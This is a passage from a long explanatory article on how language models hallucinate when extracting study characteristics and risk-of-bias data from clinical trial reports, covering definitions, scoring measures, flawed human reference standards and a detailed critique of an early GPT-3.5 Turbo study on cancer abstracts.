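# Hallucination when language models extract study characteristics and risk-of-bias data from clinical trial reports

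## What reviewers extract from a trial report, and what counts as a hallucination

Data extraction is the stage of a systematic review at which reviewers copy facts from each clinical trial report into a standard form. The work is slow, and since 2023 researchers have tested whether large language models (programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word) can do it from written instructions alone. Much of the time they can, but they also record values that the trial report does not contain or assign a real number to the wrong group of patients. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. The measured rate depends a good deal on which errors are counted and on the accuracy of the human-extracted data used for comparison.

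### Systematic reviews and the forms behind them

A systematic review answers a health question by gathering the studies that have tested it and assessing what they show together. The team first writes a protocol, then searches the databases, screens each record against fixed criteria, extracts the key data from every qualifying study, judges how sound each study is and, where it makes sense, combines the results. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that most clinical guidelines are based on such reviews, and that a single review can often take more than a year.

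The combining step is meta-analysis, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, define as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. (Their text is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of researchers known for its systematic reviews.) Most methods come down to a weighted average. If trial *i* estimates an effect Yᵢ with standard error SEᵢ, the simplest version of the pooled effect is

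Σ YᵢWᵢ / Σ Wᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

so that large, precise trials count for more. The formula also shows what one bad entry can do. Suppose a trial with 100 people in each arm (an arm is a group of participants assigned to the same treatment) reports the standard errors of its mean scores, and the reviewer enters them as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, here 10, so the trial now looks ten times as precise as it was and receives a hundred times its proper weight. The number really is in the report. It is not the number the reviewer took it for.

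Besides results, the extraction form records many descriptive details, called study characteristics. The checklist for Cochrane reviewers in *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) covers the trial's design, number of centres, dates and funding; the participants' age, sex, diagnosis and country; the components, dose and timing of each treatment; and the instrument and time point for each outcome. It then lists the results, with separate figures for each group, outcome and time point.

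Some of their advice on wording was written for human extractors but also applies to models. No item on a form should allow a blank, so the permitted answers should include "not reported" and "cannot tell" where needed. Questions should be about the article rather than the trial. For example, an extractor should record whether the article reported that participants were masked to their treatment, not whether they actually were. A report may not fully reflect what happened, so answering the second question requires inference.

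Li and colleagues point out that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice extraction errors, so the review team has to catch them during extraction. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires two people to extract outcome data independently, but calls this only "highly desirable" for study characteristics, which affect the conclusions less directly. A less time-consuming method is for one person to extract the data and a second to check it. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, searched for studies comparing the two methods and found one, by Buscemi and colleagues, on 30 trials. Independent double extraction produced fewer errors (a difference of 21.7%) and took 49 minutes longer on average, but the pooled effects hardly differed.

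### Risk of bias and RoB 2

Besides describing a trial, reviewers judge its risk of bias, meaning how likely its result is to be systematically wrong because of how researchers ran or reported the trial. For randomised trials, Cochrane recommends the 2019 tool RoB 2. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out its five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, count 22 signalling questions across the domains. The questions are fairly factual, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the reviewer answers each with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm then proposes a judgement for each domain (low risk,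 some concerns, or high risk), which the reviewer may override.

The older Cochrane tool, from 2008, had no signalling questions or algorithm. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* describes how reviewers made their own judgement and supported it with quotations. The older tool's middle option was "unclear", whereas RoB 2 uses "some concerns". RoB 2 also applies to a single result instead of a whole study, so the same trial can be at low risk of bias for deaths and at high risk for self-reported pain.

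In RoB 2, "no information" has a narrower meaning than "not reported" on an extraction form. Higgins and colleagues reserve it for cases where the report lacks the detail and the circumstances don't allow a reasonable guess. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for regulators, "probably yes" may be the right answer even when the report doesn't describe how staff concealed the allocation. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, reasoned this way in a review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. Where it was unclear from a report whether staff knew who was in which group, but the staff had an active role such as training participants to use a computer program, the reviewers answered "yes" or "probably yes".

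So a model that answers "probably yes" about something the report never mentions may be following the guidance correctly. The supporting text is a better place to look for hallucination, because Higgins and colleagues want brief direct quotations from the report beside the answers whenever possible, and a reader can check whether a quotation appears in the report.

### What a model does with the report

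To use a language model for either task, a reviewer sends it all or part of the report with an instruction, such as to give the number of participants in each arm and to answer "not reported" if the text does not contain it. This is called zero-shot prompting when the instruction includes no worked examples and the model has not been trained for the task. The model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of all the preceding text, including the report. The method works because the report strongly influences which continuations are likely, but nothing in the procedure restricts the answer to what the report contains.

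Chintalapati and colleagues built a typical set-up for RoB 2. For each signalling question, they gave the model the question, the tool's guidance on when to choose each answer, and either the whole paper or the few paragraphs that a search step had ranked closest to the question. The choice of text matters when judging whether a value is hallucinated, because the value can be missing from the supplied paragraphs, or from an abstract, and still appear in the full paper. Abstracts have been used more often than full texts. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) collected 117 publications on automated extraction up to 2024, of which only 30 used full texts.

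### One abstract, five answers

An invented abstract makes the kinds of error easier to tell apart:

> We randomly assigned 120 adults with knee osteoarthritis to drug A, 40 mg daily (61 people), or placebo (59 people) for 12 weeks. Nine people taking drug A and four taking placebo stopped treatment because of side effects. Mean pain scores fell by 18 points with drug A and by 11 points with placebo.

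A reviewer wants five items from it, and a model returns the following.

| Item | In the abstract | Model's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number randomised | 120 | 120 | Correct value |
| Mean age | Absent | 62 years | Fabrication |
| Stopped drug A because of side effects | 9 | 4 | Misstatement |
| Length of treatment | 12 weeks | Not reported | Omission |
| Source of funding | Absent | Not reported | Correct abstention |

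The fabricated age is plausible for people with knee osteoarthritis, so it would not stand out to a checker. The misstatement is in one respect even harder to spot, because anyone who searches the abstract for "four" will find that word.

The term "hallucination" entered language technology through machine translation, where, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Lee and colleagues used it in 2019 for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation soon widened it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the division that most later work repeats, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is something the source can neither support nor contradict. The four withdrawals are therefore intrinsic and the age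 of 62 is extrinsic. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to medicine. In one of its examples, which is close to data extraction, GPT-4 had trouble with the word "unhelmeted" when reading clinical notes to record whether patients had worn a helmet.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) stresses. The full paper of the invented trial might well give a mean age of 62. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), however, applies the term "extrinsic" only to outputs that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify, so a correct guess of 62 would not count. The stricter reading, which counts the guess even if it is correct, is right for a systematic review because a reviewer has to be able to trace each entry to a place in a document.

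Studies of models at work on trial reports and systematic reviews have drawn the line in other ways again. *Trial Files*, which checked 30 model-written trial summaries against their abstracts, counted "any fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement", and accepted "not reported" where that was correct. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* drops the word, on the ground that it implies perception and consciousness, in favour of "confabulation" for data with no basis in the source and "error" for data that the model mishandled or left out. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* has a list of six error types on which fabrication, omission and misinterpretation are separate entries. Applied to the invented abstract, the definitions give these verdicts:

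| Definition in | Age "62" | "4" withdrawals | Length "not reported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Arguable |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Yes, unless outside sources confirm it | Yes, intrinsic | Arguable |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Arguable |
| *Trial Files* | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication |
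| *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* | Yes, as "confabulation" | No, an "error" | No, an "error" |
| *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* | Yes | Unclear | No, an omission |

The last column is awkward because leaving a cell empty claims nothing about the document, whereas entering "not reported" makes a claim that is false in this case. The "unclear" entry is there because that study lists "inaccurate attribution of study content" as an example of hallucination but also has a separate category for incorrect representation of the source. A number from the wrong arm fits both, and the first author decided doubtful cases.

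The same five answers therefore contain one, two or three hallucinations, depending on the definition. This inconsistency is a practical obstacle to combining studies. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* lists varying definitions among its reasons for not pooling results across 21 sources. For extraction, the most workable convention is to call an output a hallucination when the supplied report does not support it, whether it is fabricated or misstated, and to count omissions separately. The harm differs because a reviewer who sees "not reported" knows where to look again, whereas a plausible but unsupported number gives no sign that it needs checking.

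### Scoring the answers

Evaluators compare a model's answers with a reference standard, meaning human-made data they treat as correct. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all answers that match the standard, including correct abstentions. Accuracy can be very misleading when most reports lack the item being extracted.

Take 100 trial reports, of which only 10 give the participants' mean income. A model works through all of them, with this outcome:

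| | Right value | Wrong value | "Not reported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reports that give the income | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 reports that do not | – | 5 | 85 |

Accuracy is (8 + 85)/100, or 93%. A program that answered "not reported" all 100 times without reading anything would score 90%. Of the model's 93 correct answers, 85 came from the easy task of recognizing that the information was absent, so its three-point lead over that program is a poor measure of its ability to extract data.

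Precision and recall do not count correct abstentions. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right. The model supplied 14 values and 8 were right, so its precision is 8/14, or 57%. Recall is the share of the available values that the model found, which is 8/10, or 80%. The program that always prints "not reported" has a recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The model's F1 is 0.67, and F1 falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

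Denominators matter just as much for hallucination rates. The five fabrications are 5% of all answers, just under 6% of the answers where there was nothing to find, and 36% of the values supplied. All three figures are accurate, and a paper could report any of them as its fabrication rate. Papers often omit the more informative figures. Schmidt and colleagues found that the reporting of quantitative results, especially recall, got worse as publications turned to large language models.

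For judgements such as risk of bias, where there may be no plainly right answer, researchers usually report agreement between two raters. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall proportion of each answer but assigned the answers to reports at random. Suppose the only question is whether each of the 100 reports gives an income. The human reference has "yes" for 10 reports and the model has "yes" for 14, and they agree on 94 (9 yes, 85 no). Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.788, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.788)/(1 − 0.788), or about 0.72. The program that always prints "not reported" agrees with the reference 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

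The same percentage agreement can thus go with quite different kappas. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared ratings of the same trials in different reviews under the older tool. Reviewers agreed 66.7% of the time on both selective reporting and "other sources of bias", but kappa was 0.45 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Kappas are customarily labelled slight (up to 0.20), fair (to 0.40), moderate (to 0.60), substantial (to 0.80) or almost perfect (above 0.80), as in the surgical review *Quadriceps, hamstring and patella tendon autografts for primary anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction*.

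### How good the human data are

All of these scores treat the human data as correct, but people make many extraction errors. Tahmasebi and colleagues put the error rate at around 15% of extracted items, with most errors being minor, such as rounding. They cite a review by Mathes and colleagues, which covers primary studies that measured different things. The study in that review that best matches the 15% figure is Horton and colleagues (2010), which compared extractors with little, moderate and long experience and detected no difference between them. Median rates of inaccurate entries were between 13.6% and 15.7%, but omissions added another 10.0% to 12.1%, for a total of roughly a quarter.

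A closer source for the 15% is the randomised trial whose protocol is *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*. Its 26 pairs of extractors made errors in 15% of items when both worked independently and then settled their differences, and in 16% when one extracted and the other checked. This is a concern because careful teams use independent extraction by two people to make reference standards. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a crossover trial with 100 postgraduate students, reached the conclusion in its title.

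Other primary studies report higher figures, partly because they count more things as errors. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that drew on the same eight studies. Mathes and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the numbers were inaccurate, depending on the outcome and the review, but that in 8% to 42% of cases the reviewers had selected different data. Counting a different selection as an error assumes that one team's choice was right. Gøtzsche and colleagues rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found errors in at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses. Jones and colleagues found errors in half of the reviews they examined, including standard errors entered as standard deviations. Every such error changed a summary result, but they judged that none changed a review's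 conclusions.

If the reference standard is wrong in 15% of items, a model that copied every value perfectly would score 85%, and the evaluators would record the rest as its mistakes. Some would look like hallucinations. Where the human extractor overlooked a value and wrote "not reported", a model that finds the value appears to have fabricated it. The true distortion is probably smaller, because rounding errors don't count under lenient scoring, but the problem does arise in practice. The database used to score GPT-3.5 Turbo on cancer trial abstracts had flaws. A gap of two or three points between models, or between a model and a person, means little until someone has checked the disagreements against the reports.

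Human judgments are an even weaker reference standard for risk of bias, because raters often disagree. D'Souza and colleagues cite a test by Minozzi and colleagues (2020) in which four raters independently applied RoB 2 to 70 trials. Their agreement was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When raters later used a guidance document written for the particular review, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.42. *The composite quality score* cites overall agreement of only 0.42 after raters had spent 40 hours over three months on calibration. Chintalapati and colleagues had two annotators answer 440 signalling questions on 20 papers and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, but both annotators saw a model's suggested answers, which may have raised their agreement.

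Agreement improves when a team writes down its own rules. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports higher kappas than earlier studies of the older tool. It suggests that one reason is that its raters had agreed on rules in advance, such as which safeguards on a sealed envelope count as adequate concealment. D'Souza and colleagues kept a similar document for RoB 2. But such rules are specific to one review, and a model given only the general guidance does not have them. Part of its disagreement with the reference standard will come from conventions that another trained reviewer would not have known either. Published judgements are no more reliable as a reference standard. D'Souza and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 267 non-Cochrane reviews in which 81.7% had applied RoB 2 to whole studies, although its guidance requires applying it to particular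 outcomes.

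## GPT-3.5 Turbo on cancer trial abstracts

In July 2023, Kartchner, Al-Hussaini and colleagues published *Zero-Shot Information Extraction for Clinical Meta-Analysis using Large Language Models*, to their knowledge the first detailed evaluation of generative models extracting data for clinical meta-analysis. They gave two models the abstracts of cancer studies and compared the answers with data that people had already extracted. The stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the one behind the early ChatGPT), is long out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The error analysis is more useful today. In it, they describe a model filling gaps in an abstract with plausible numbers. They also acknowledge that the human extractors had read the full papers while the models had not, which makes many of the scores hard to interpret.

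### Two databases made by hand

The first set of human data came from ReMedy, a database of studies in which researchers gave cancer patients drugs originally approved for other uses. Its public web page, Morningside Center's *ReMedy-Cancer Research Database* at Emory University, lets patients, physicians and prospective investigators search by cancer type, drug and study type. Master's students in public health made the entries, taking 60 to 90 minutes for an average abstract, and every clinical trial entry was reviewed at least twice. For each article, the models had to supply the study type, cancer type, cancer stage, drug name, treatment timing, dosage, sample size and concurrent standard treatment, meaning the usual cancer therapy given alongside the repurposed drug. They also had to write a summary using a fixed template.

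The second set concerned chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that doctors treat with tyrosine kinase inhibitors. Most patients take these drugs indefinitely, so the side effects matter. In *Hematological Adverse Events with Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*, Kronick, Chen and colleagues (2023) pooled 70 studies to estimate how often patients on each drug had blood-related side effects such as anaemia (too few red cells), neutropenia (too few of one kind of white cell) and thrombocytopenia (too few platelets). Six trained reviewers extracted the data independently and in duplicate, and a quality-control team checked all of it. Independent double extraction still leaves errors in about 15% of items.

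The leukaemia data are harder to extract than most of ReMedy because each count belongs to one drug, one phase of the disease (chronic, accelerated or blast) and one side effect. A single article can contain many such counts, and a model can attach any of them to the wrong phase.

Most of the data cover the common side effects. Kartchner and colleagues list 61 articles for thrombocytopenia, 55 for neutropenia and 50 for anaemia, compared with 16 for pancytopenia (a shortage of all types of blood cell), 13 for myelosuppression (reduced production of blood cells in the bone marrow) and 3 for aplastic anaemia (failure of that production). Kronick and colleagues give the same figures as counts of data points. A trial comparing two drugs could supply two data points, so the number of articles may be lower.

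### Models, prompts and clean-up

Kartchner and colleagues chose models that researchers on ordinary budgets could afford. Besides GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used GPT-JT, an open model with 6 billion parameters that Together had developed from GPT-J. They wrote the first prompts with someone who had helped to curate each database, then revised them over several rounds. They describe no articles held back for a final test. Schmidt (2025), in *Data-Extraction Automation in Systematic Reviews*, found this gap to be common in studies of language models. It can inflate the scores, because a prompt may end up suited to the articles used to revise it.

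For ReMedy, each field had its own question, sometimes with a list of permitted answers. The sample-size prompt asked how many patients had enrolled and added "Please give only the number and no other words."

Kartchner and colleagues extracted the leukaemia data in two stages. The model first identified which drugs, disease phases and side effects from fixed lists appeared in the abstract. A program then asked it for a patient count for each combination it had identified, such as the number of chronic-phase patients taking imatinib who had anaemia. It was told to return a single integer, or "n/a" if the abstract did not give the number. The researchers had also tried to get all of this in one templated answer, but the output was too inconsistent for a program to read.

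The study ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with the sampling setting p at 0, which in effect makes the model choose the likeliest continuation at every step, so random sampling does not explain the numbers it made up. The study capped most answers at 30 tokens (word fragments) and summaries at 256, and the 256-token limit cut some summaries short.

Neither model kept to the required format. GPT-3.5 Turbo often added explanations to answers that should have been one word or number, and sometimes wrote a sentence saying the information was missing when the prompt required "n/a". GPT-JT generated new questions after its answer, so the team discarded everything after the first line break. For fields with fixed options, a program compared the spelling of each answer with the permitted values and usually accepted a match of 80% or more. Anything below the threshold counted as wrong.

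For cancer type and concurrent treatment, each model also had to convert its own free-text answers into the permitted terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo successfully converted more than 95% of values and GPT-JT fewer than 10%, so the team scored GPT-JT's unconverted answers instead. Some of the gap between the models' scores on cancer type may therefore come from the wording of their answers.

### Scores by field on ReMedy

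Most of the ReMedy fields have one right answer and are scored by accuracy. Sample size had to match exactly. For dosage, the team accepted answers whose wording was close enough to the right answer, because "40mg BID" and "40 mg twice daily" are the same dose. They chose the similarity cutoff by looking at examples.

Study type can have several labels and is scored by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels that the human entry and the model's output share divided by the number that appear in either. If the human entry is "phase 2, randomised, double blind" and the model's output is "phase 2, randomised, placebo controlled", they share two of four labels, so the score is 0.5.

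| ReMedy field | Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-JT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type | Accuracy | 0.897 | 0.510 |
| Sample size | Accuracy | 0.719 | 0.638 |
| Study type | Jaccard | 0.584 | 0.375 |
| Dosage | Loose accuracy | 0.461 | 0.083 |
| Summary | Word-overlap F1 | 0.421 | 0.188 |
| Cancer stage | Accuracy | 0.403 | 0.224 |
| Treatment timing | Accuracy | 0.235 | 0.564 |
| Concurrent standard treatment | Accuracy | 0.135 | 0.192 |

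(The original table has a row for "treatment type", which appears to be treatment timing, and no row for drug name.)

Overlapping category definitions can lower a score, so the bottom half of this table does not reliably rank the facts by how hard they are to find. The cancer-stage prompt defined "early" as stages 0 to 3, "advanced" as stages 3 to 4 and "metastatic" as stage 4. A trial in stage 4 patients fits both "advanced" and "metastatic", and if the curator chose one and the model the other, the model was marked wrong even though it had not misread anything.

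The prompt for concurrent treatment, "What is the standard of care?", is worse because it could mean the usual treatment for that cancer, whether or not anyone in the trial received it. The printed list of options includes chemo-radiation but not surgery, hormone therapy or chemotherapy alone, though the paper indicates elsewhere that the models had no list for this field. Oddly, GPT-JT, which was much weaker on most fields, scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on this one and more than twice as high on treatment timing. These scores probably depended at least as much on the labels as on how well the models read the abstracts.

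Later evaluations with cleaner categories produced much higher scores. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither could enrol. The models could also answer "unclear". Excluding those answers, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) was 0.91 for GPT-5.2, 0.93 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.5. The question was about eligibility, which is not quite the same as cancer stage, so better models can explain only part of the increase from 0.403.

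Something similar holds for sample size. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested eight small open models on 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Most scored close to 94%, compared with 71.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on ReMedy. The prompt included five worked examples, so it was not zero-shot. The models could also answer "missing", which was correct for 22 of the abstracts, and the human reviewers had taken their figures from the same abstracts that the models read. A perfect score was therefore possible, which may not have been the case on ReMedy.

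The summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's summary and the human one, with gaps allowed, and computes precision, recall and F1 from its length. The blank template alone scored an F1 of 0.170, and a summary that matched the human one except for the size of the control group would lose almost nothing. The score of 0.421 therefore gives hardly any information about hallucination, even though much of the hallucination seems to have occurred in the summaries.

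### Side-effect counts and the "n/a" answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the drugs and disease phases well in the leukaemia abstracts but extracted the counts poorly, even though the scoring accepted a count that was off by one.

| Leukaemia item | Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-JT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease phases | Jaccard | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Drugs | Jaccard | 0.870 | 0.448 |
| Side effects present | Jaccard | 0.500 | 0.466 |
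| Number treated | Accuracy | 0.444 | 0.154 |
| Anaemia count | Accuracy, within 1 | 0.244 | 0.308 |
| Neutropenia count | Accuracy, within 1 | 0.133 | 0.179 |
| Thrombocytopenia count | Accuracy, within 1 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| All grades or severe only | Accuracy | 0.044 | 0.128 |
| Pancytopenia count | Accuracy, within 1 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| Myelosuppression count | Accuracy, within 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
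| Aplastic anaemia count | Accuracy, within 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the last three rows are high, but these side effects hardly ever occur in the data. The right answer was nearly always "n/a", so a program that always returned "n/a" would have scored about as well, as with the income figures earlier. Kartchner and colleagues note that the side effects are rare, but they also call the result promising, as a sign that models can avoid making up values when the data are missing.

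That reading seems too generous. They describe GPT-JT as more inclined to fabricate numbers when the answer was absent, yet it scored at least as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three. The two-stage procedure may explain this, because the program asked for a count only where the model had already picked the side effect from the list. If a model didn't pick aplastic anaemia, it was never asked how many patients had it. Most of these correct "n/a" entries may record only that the model didn't select a side effect, which is much easier to get right than declining to give a number on request.

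The counts for common side effects are more informative, but the sample is small. The paper doesn't give the number of items scored. The smallest denominators that fit the printed decimals are 45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39 for GPT-JT. If those are the real denominators, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 11 of 45 anaemia counts right (95% confidence interval about 14% to 39%) and GPT-JT got 12 of 39. The two models were then scored on different sets of items, and GPT-JT's lead on anaemia is too small to show that it was more accurate.

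The score of 0.044 for severity is oddly low. The question was whether the study listed side effects of all grades or only the severe ones. If every human entry was one or the other, always giving the more common answer would have been right at least half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo must have answered "n/a" or picked the wrong option almost every time. One possible explanation is that abstracts tend to mention only the severe events, while the full paper has a table of all of them, but Kartchner and colleagues do not discuss this.

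Matching each number to the right role and analysis is still difficult for much newer models. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) reports near-zero reliability for complete records, which require every number to be matched correctly. The models could recognise the separate pieces but made errors when combining them, for example by swapping roles or attributing a number to the wrong analysis.

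### Control groups that did not exist

Kartchner and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo's two most common hallucinations on ReMedy were giving wrong numbers of patients for the treatment and control groups and describing control groups in studies that had none. The wrong numbers mostly appeared when the source did not state group sizes and the model divided the total equally.

Suppose a trial assigns 60 patients to a new drug and 30 to standard treatment, but the abstract gives only the total of 90. If the model enters 45 for each group, the fabricated numbers are hard to catch because they add up to the correct total. A reviewer who relied on them would calculate the pooled result with two wrong denominators.

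An even split is a pretty good guess. Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2023), in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, reviewed 186 such trials and found that 75.8% planned equal groups and 17.2% planned a two-to-one ratio. But equal allocation seldom produces exactly equal groups. Gray, Bressington and colleagues (2025), in *Perils of Precisely Equal Group Size in Randomised Controlled Trials*, compare simple randomisation to flipping a coin, and 100 flips produce exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. Many trials randomise in small balanced blocks, which keeps the groups closer in size. The guess will usually be near the truth and often off by a few patients, but it is a fabrication even when it is exactly right.

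Abstracts often create the opportunity for this error. In *Reporting quality of abstracts in phase III clinical trials of systemic therapy*, Sivendran, Newport and colleagues (2015) checked 174 abstracts of trials in metastatic cancer and found the number randomised to each group in only 46%. Those abstracts date from 2009 to 2011, and reporting improved a little over that period, so the share may be higher now. The full paper would normally give these numbers.

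The prompts probably contributed too. None of the separate ReMedy questions asked for group sizes, but the summary template had one line for the intervention and its number of patients and another for the control and its number. The instructions didn't say what to do if a study had only one group or an abstract gave only the total, so a model that followed the template had to put something after "Control". Kartchner and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it is hard to see where else the invented groups could have come from. If they did come from the template, the most common hallucinations in the study had no effect on the sample-size score of 0.719, which covered only the total, and very little effect on the summary score.

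The paper also reports a third kind of hallucination, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed a subtype that the abstract did not give. The account is confusing because one passage says the model correctly detects that the study subtype is absent and responds accordingly, while another says it tends to guess when the disease subtype is missing. Both may well have happened, on different abstracts, but the paper gives no count of either.

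The paper gives no rate for any of the hallucinations. It describes them as happening "occasionally" and identifies the most common ones. Calculating a rate of invented control groups would require the number of single-group studies among the articles and the number of summaries that gave such a study a control group, and the paper includes neither figure.

The examples suggest that allowing the model to answer "not reported" reduces hallucination. The specific GPT-3.5 Turbo hallucinations all concern ReMedy, where the prompts for sample size and for the summary had no such option. The leukaemia prompts for counts included an instruction to reply "n/a" if the number was missing, which is close to Cochrane's advice on forms for human extractors. But the team did not test the same question on the same abstracts with and without the "n/a" option. Comparing the two databases is not a fair substitute,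 because their articles and questions differ and the leukaemia scores do not separate fabricated counts from misread ones.

### Abstracts scored against full papers

Kartchner and colleagues acknowledge that the curators of both databases worked from full texts. The models had only abstracts, as in most extraction studies up to 2024. The abstracts often lacked specific numerical results, especially in the leukaemia data, so a model that correctly answered "n/a" was marked wrong because a curator had found the number in the full text.

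This mismatch could account for a large part of the low scores. If only 15 of the 45 abstracts gave the anaemia count, a perfect reader would have scored 33%, and 24% would be a respectable result, but if 40 gave it, 24% would be very poor. The paper doesn't report how many did. The mismatch can also raise scores, because a guess that happens to agree with the full paper counts as correct. This scoring penalises a model for abstaining and sometimes rewards it for making things up, whereas a systematic reviewer needs a model that abstains when the abstract doesn't give the answer.

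Windisch and colleagues had the same mismatch in a milder form. They based their final labels on the full papers, which moved seven of the 200 trials (3.5%) from "metastatic" to "both" because the abstract had mentioned only metastatic disease. Such omissions would probably be far more common for a count of patients with neutropenia than for this broad category. GPT-5.2 answered "unclear" in 13.8% of runs, and its overall accuracy of 78.5% seems to count those answers as errors, although it did well on the trials it classified.

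Kartchner and colleagues looked at the 30 abstracts with the lowest summary scores and found that 20 had incomplete human summaries, including three with no summary at all. For two more, the article was no longer in the database or was listed there under a different identifier. Errors by the model presumably explain the other eight low scores.

The scores changed little when the team recalculated them without the faulty entries. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 rose from 0.421 to 0.441 for summary, from 0.897 to 0.904 for cancer type and from 0.719 to 0.720 for sample size. The gaps in those entries therefore do not explain the weak results on stage or dosage. However, the team chose the 30 articles by their summary scores, so a wrong dosage or stage in any other article would have stayed in the reference standard.

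In a wider check, Courvoisier and colleagues had another reviewer reconsider the sample size in every abstract where at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one. The reviewer sided with the models in 18 of these 45 abstracts. The human reference was still 98.3% accurate, so the corrections made a difference of less than two percentage points. The difference could be much larger for a rough database like ReMedy.

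### Blinding and randomisation as labels

Kartchner and colleagues did not test risk-of-bias judgements. The closest test was the study-type field, for which GPT-3.5 Turbo chose all the labels that applied from a list with the trial phases, "randomized", "double blind", "open label", "placebo controlled" and "pilot studies". It scored 0.584 and detected every label correctly for 33% of the articles.

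Reviewers need these facts to judge bias, but the labels alone are of limited use. Under RoB 2, reviewers assess how the investigators generated the allocation sequence and whether they concealed it, and an abstract that includes the word "randomised" usually gives neither detail. Sivendran and colleagues found the method of allocation in 13% of their abstracts and any statement about blinding in 24%. *Assessing the reporting quality of adult neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials* gives 38.9% for the allocation strategy and 27.8% for blinding in a smaller, more recent set of 36 brain-cancer trials.

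A model can also guess at blinding, as it can with group size. In Haslam and colleagues' sample, 82.3% of the phase II trials were open label, meaning that patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. A model that wrote "open label" whenever the abstract didn't mention blinding would be right about four times in five on trials like these, even though nothing in the text supported those answers. A Jaccard score against full-paper data would count the correct guesses as matches.

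Newer models are considerably better at finding such design details when they have the article itself. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* tested several of them, zero-shot, on judging whether trial articles met the items of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.89. The models were judging how completely each article described its methods, which differs from judging risk of bias because an article can fully describe a badly flawed method.

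## Study characteristics from full papers: small tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

A model given the full paper can in principle find everything the human extractor found, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often could not do this from cancer abstracts. Two small tests from late 2023 give an early indication of which study characteristics the models could extract. The test of GPT-3.5 Turbo used full papers, but the test of GPT-4 used abstracts, so evidence on GPT-4 with full papers has to come from other studies.

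### Seventeen papers on diabetic retinopathy

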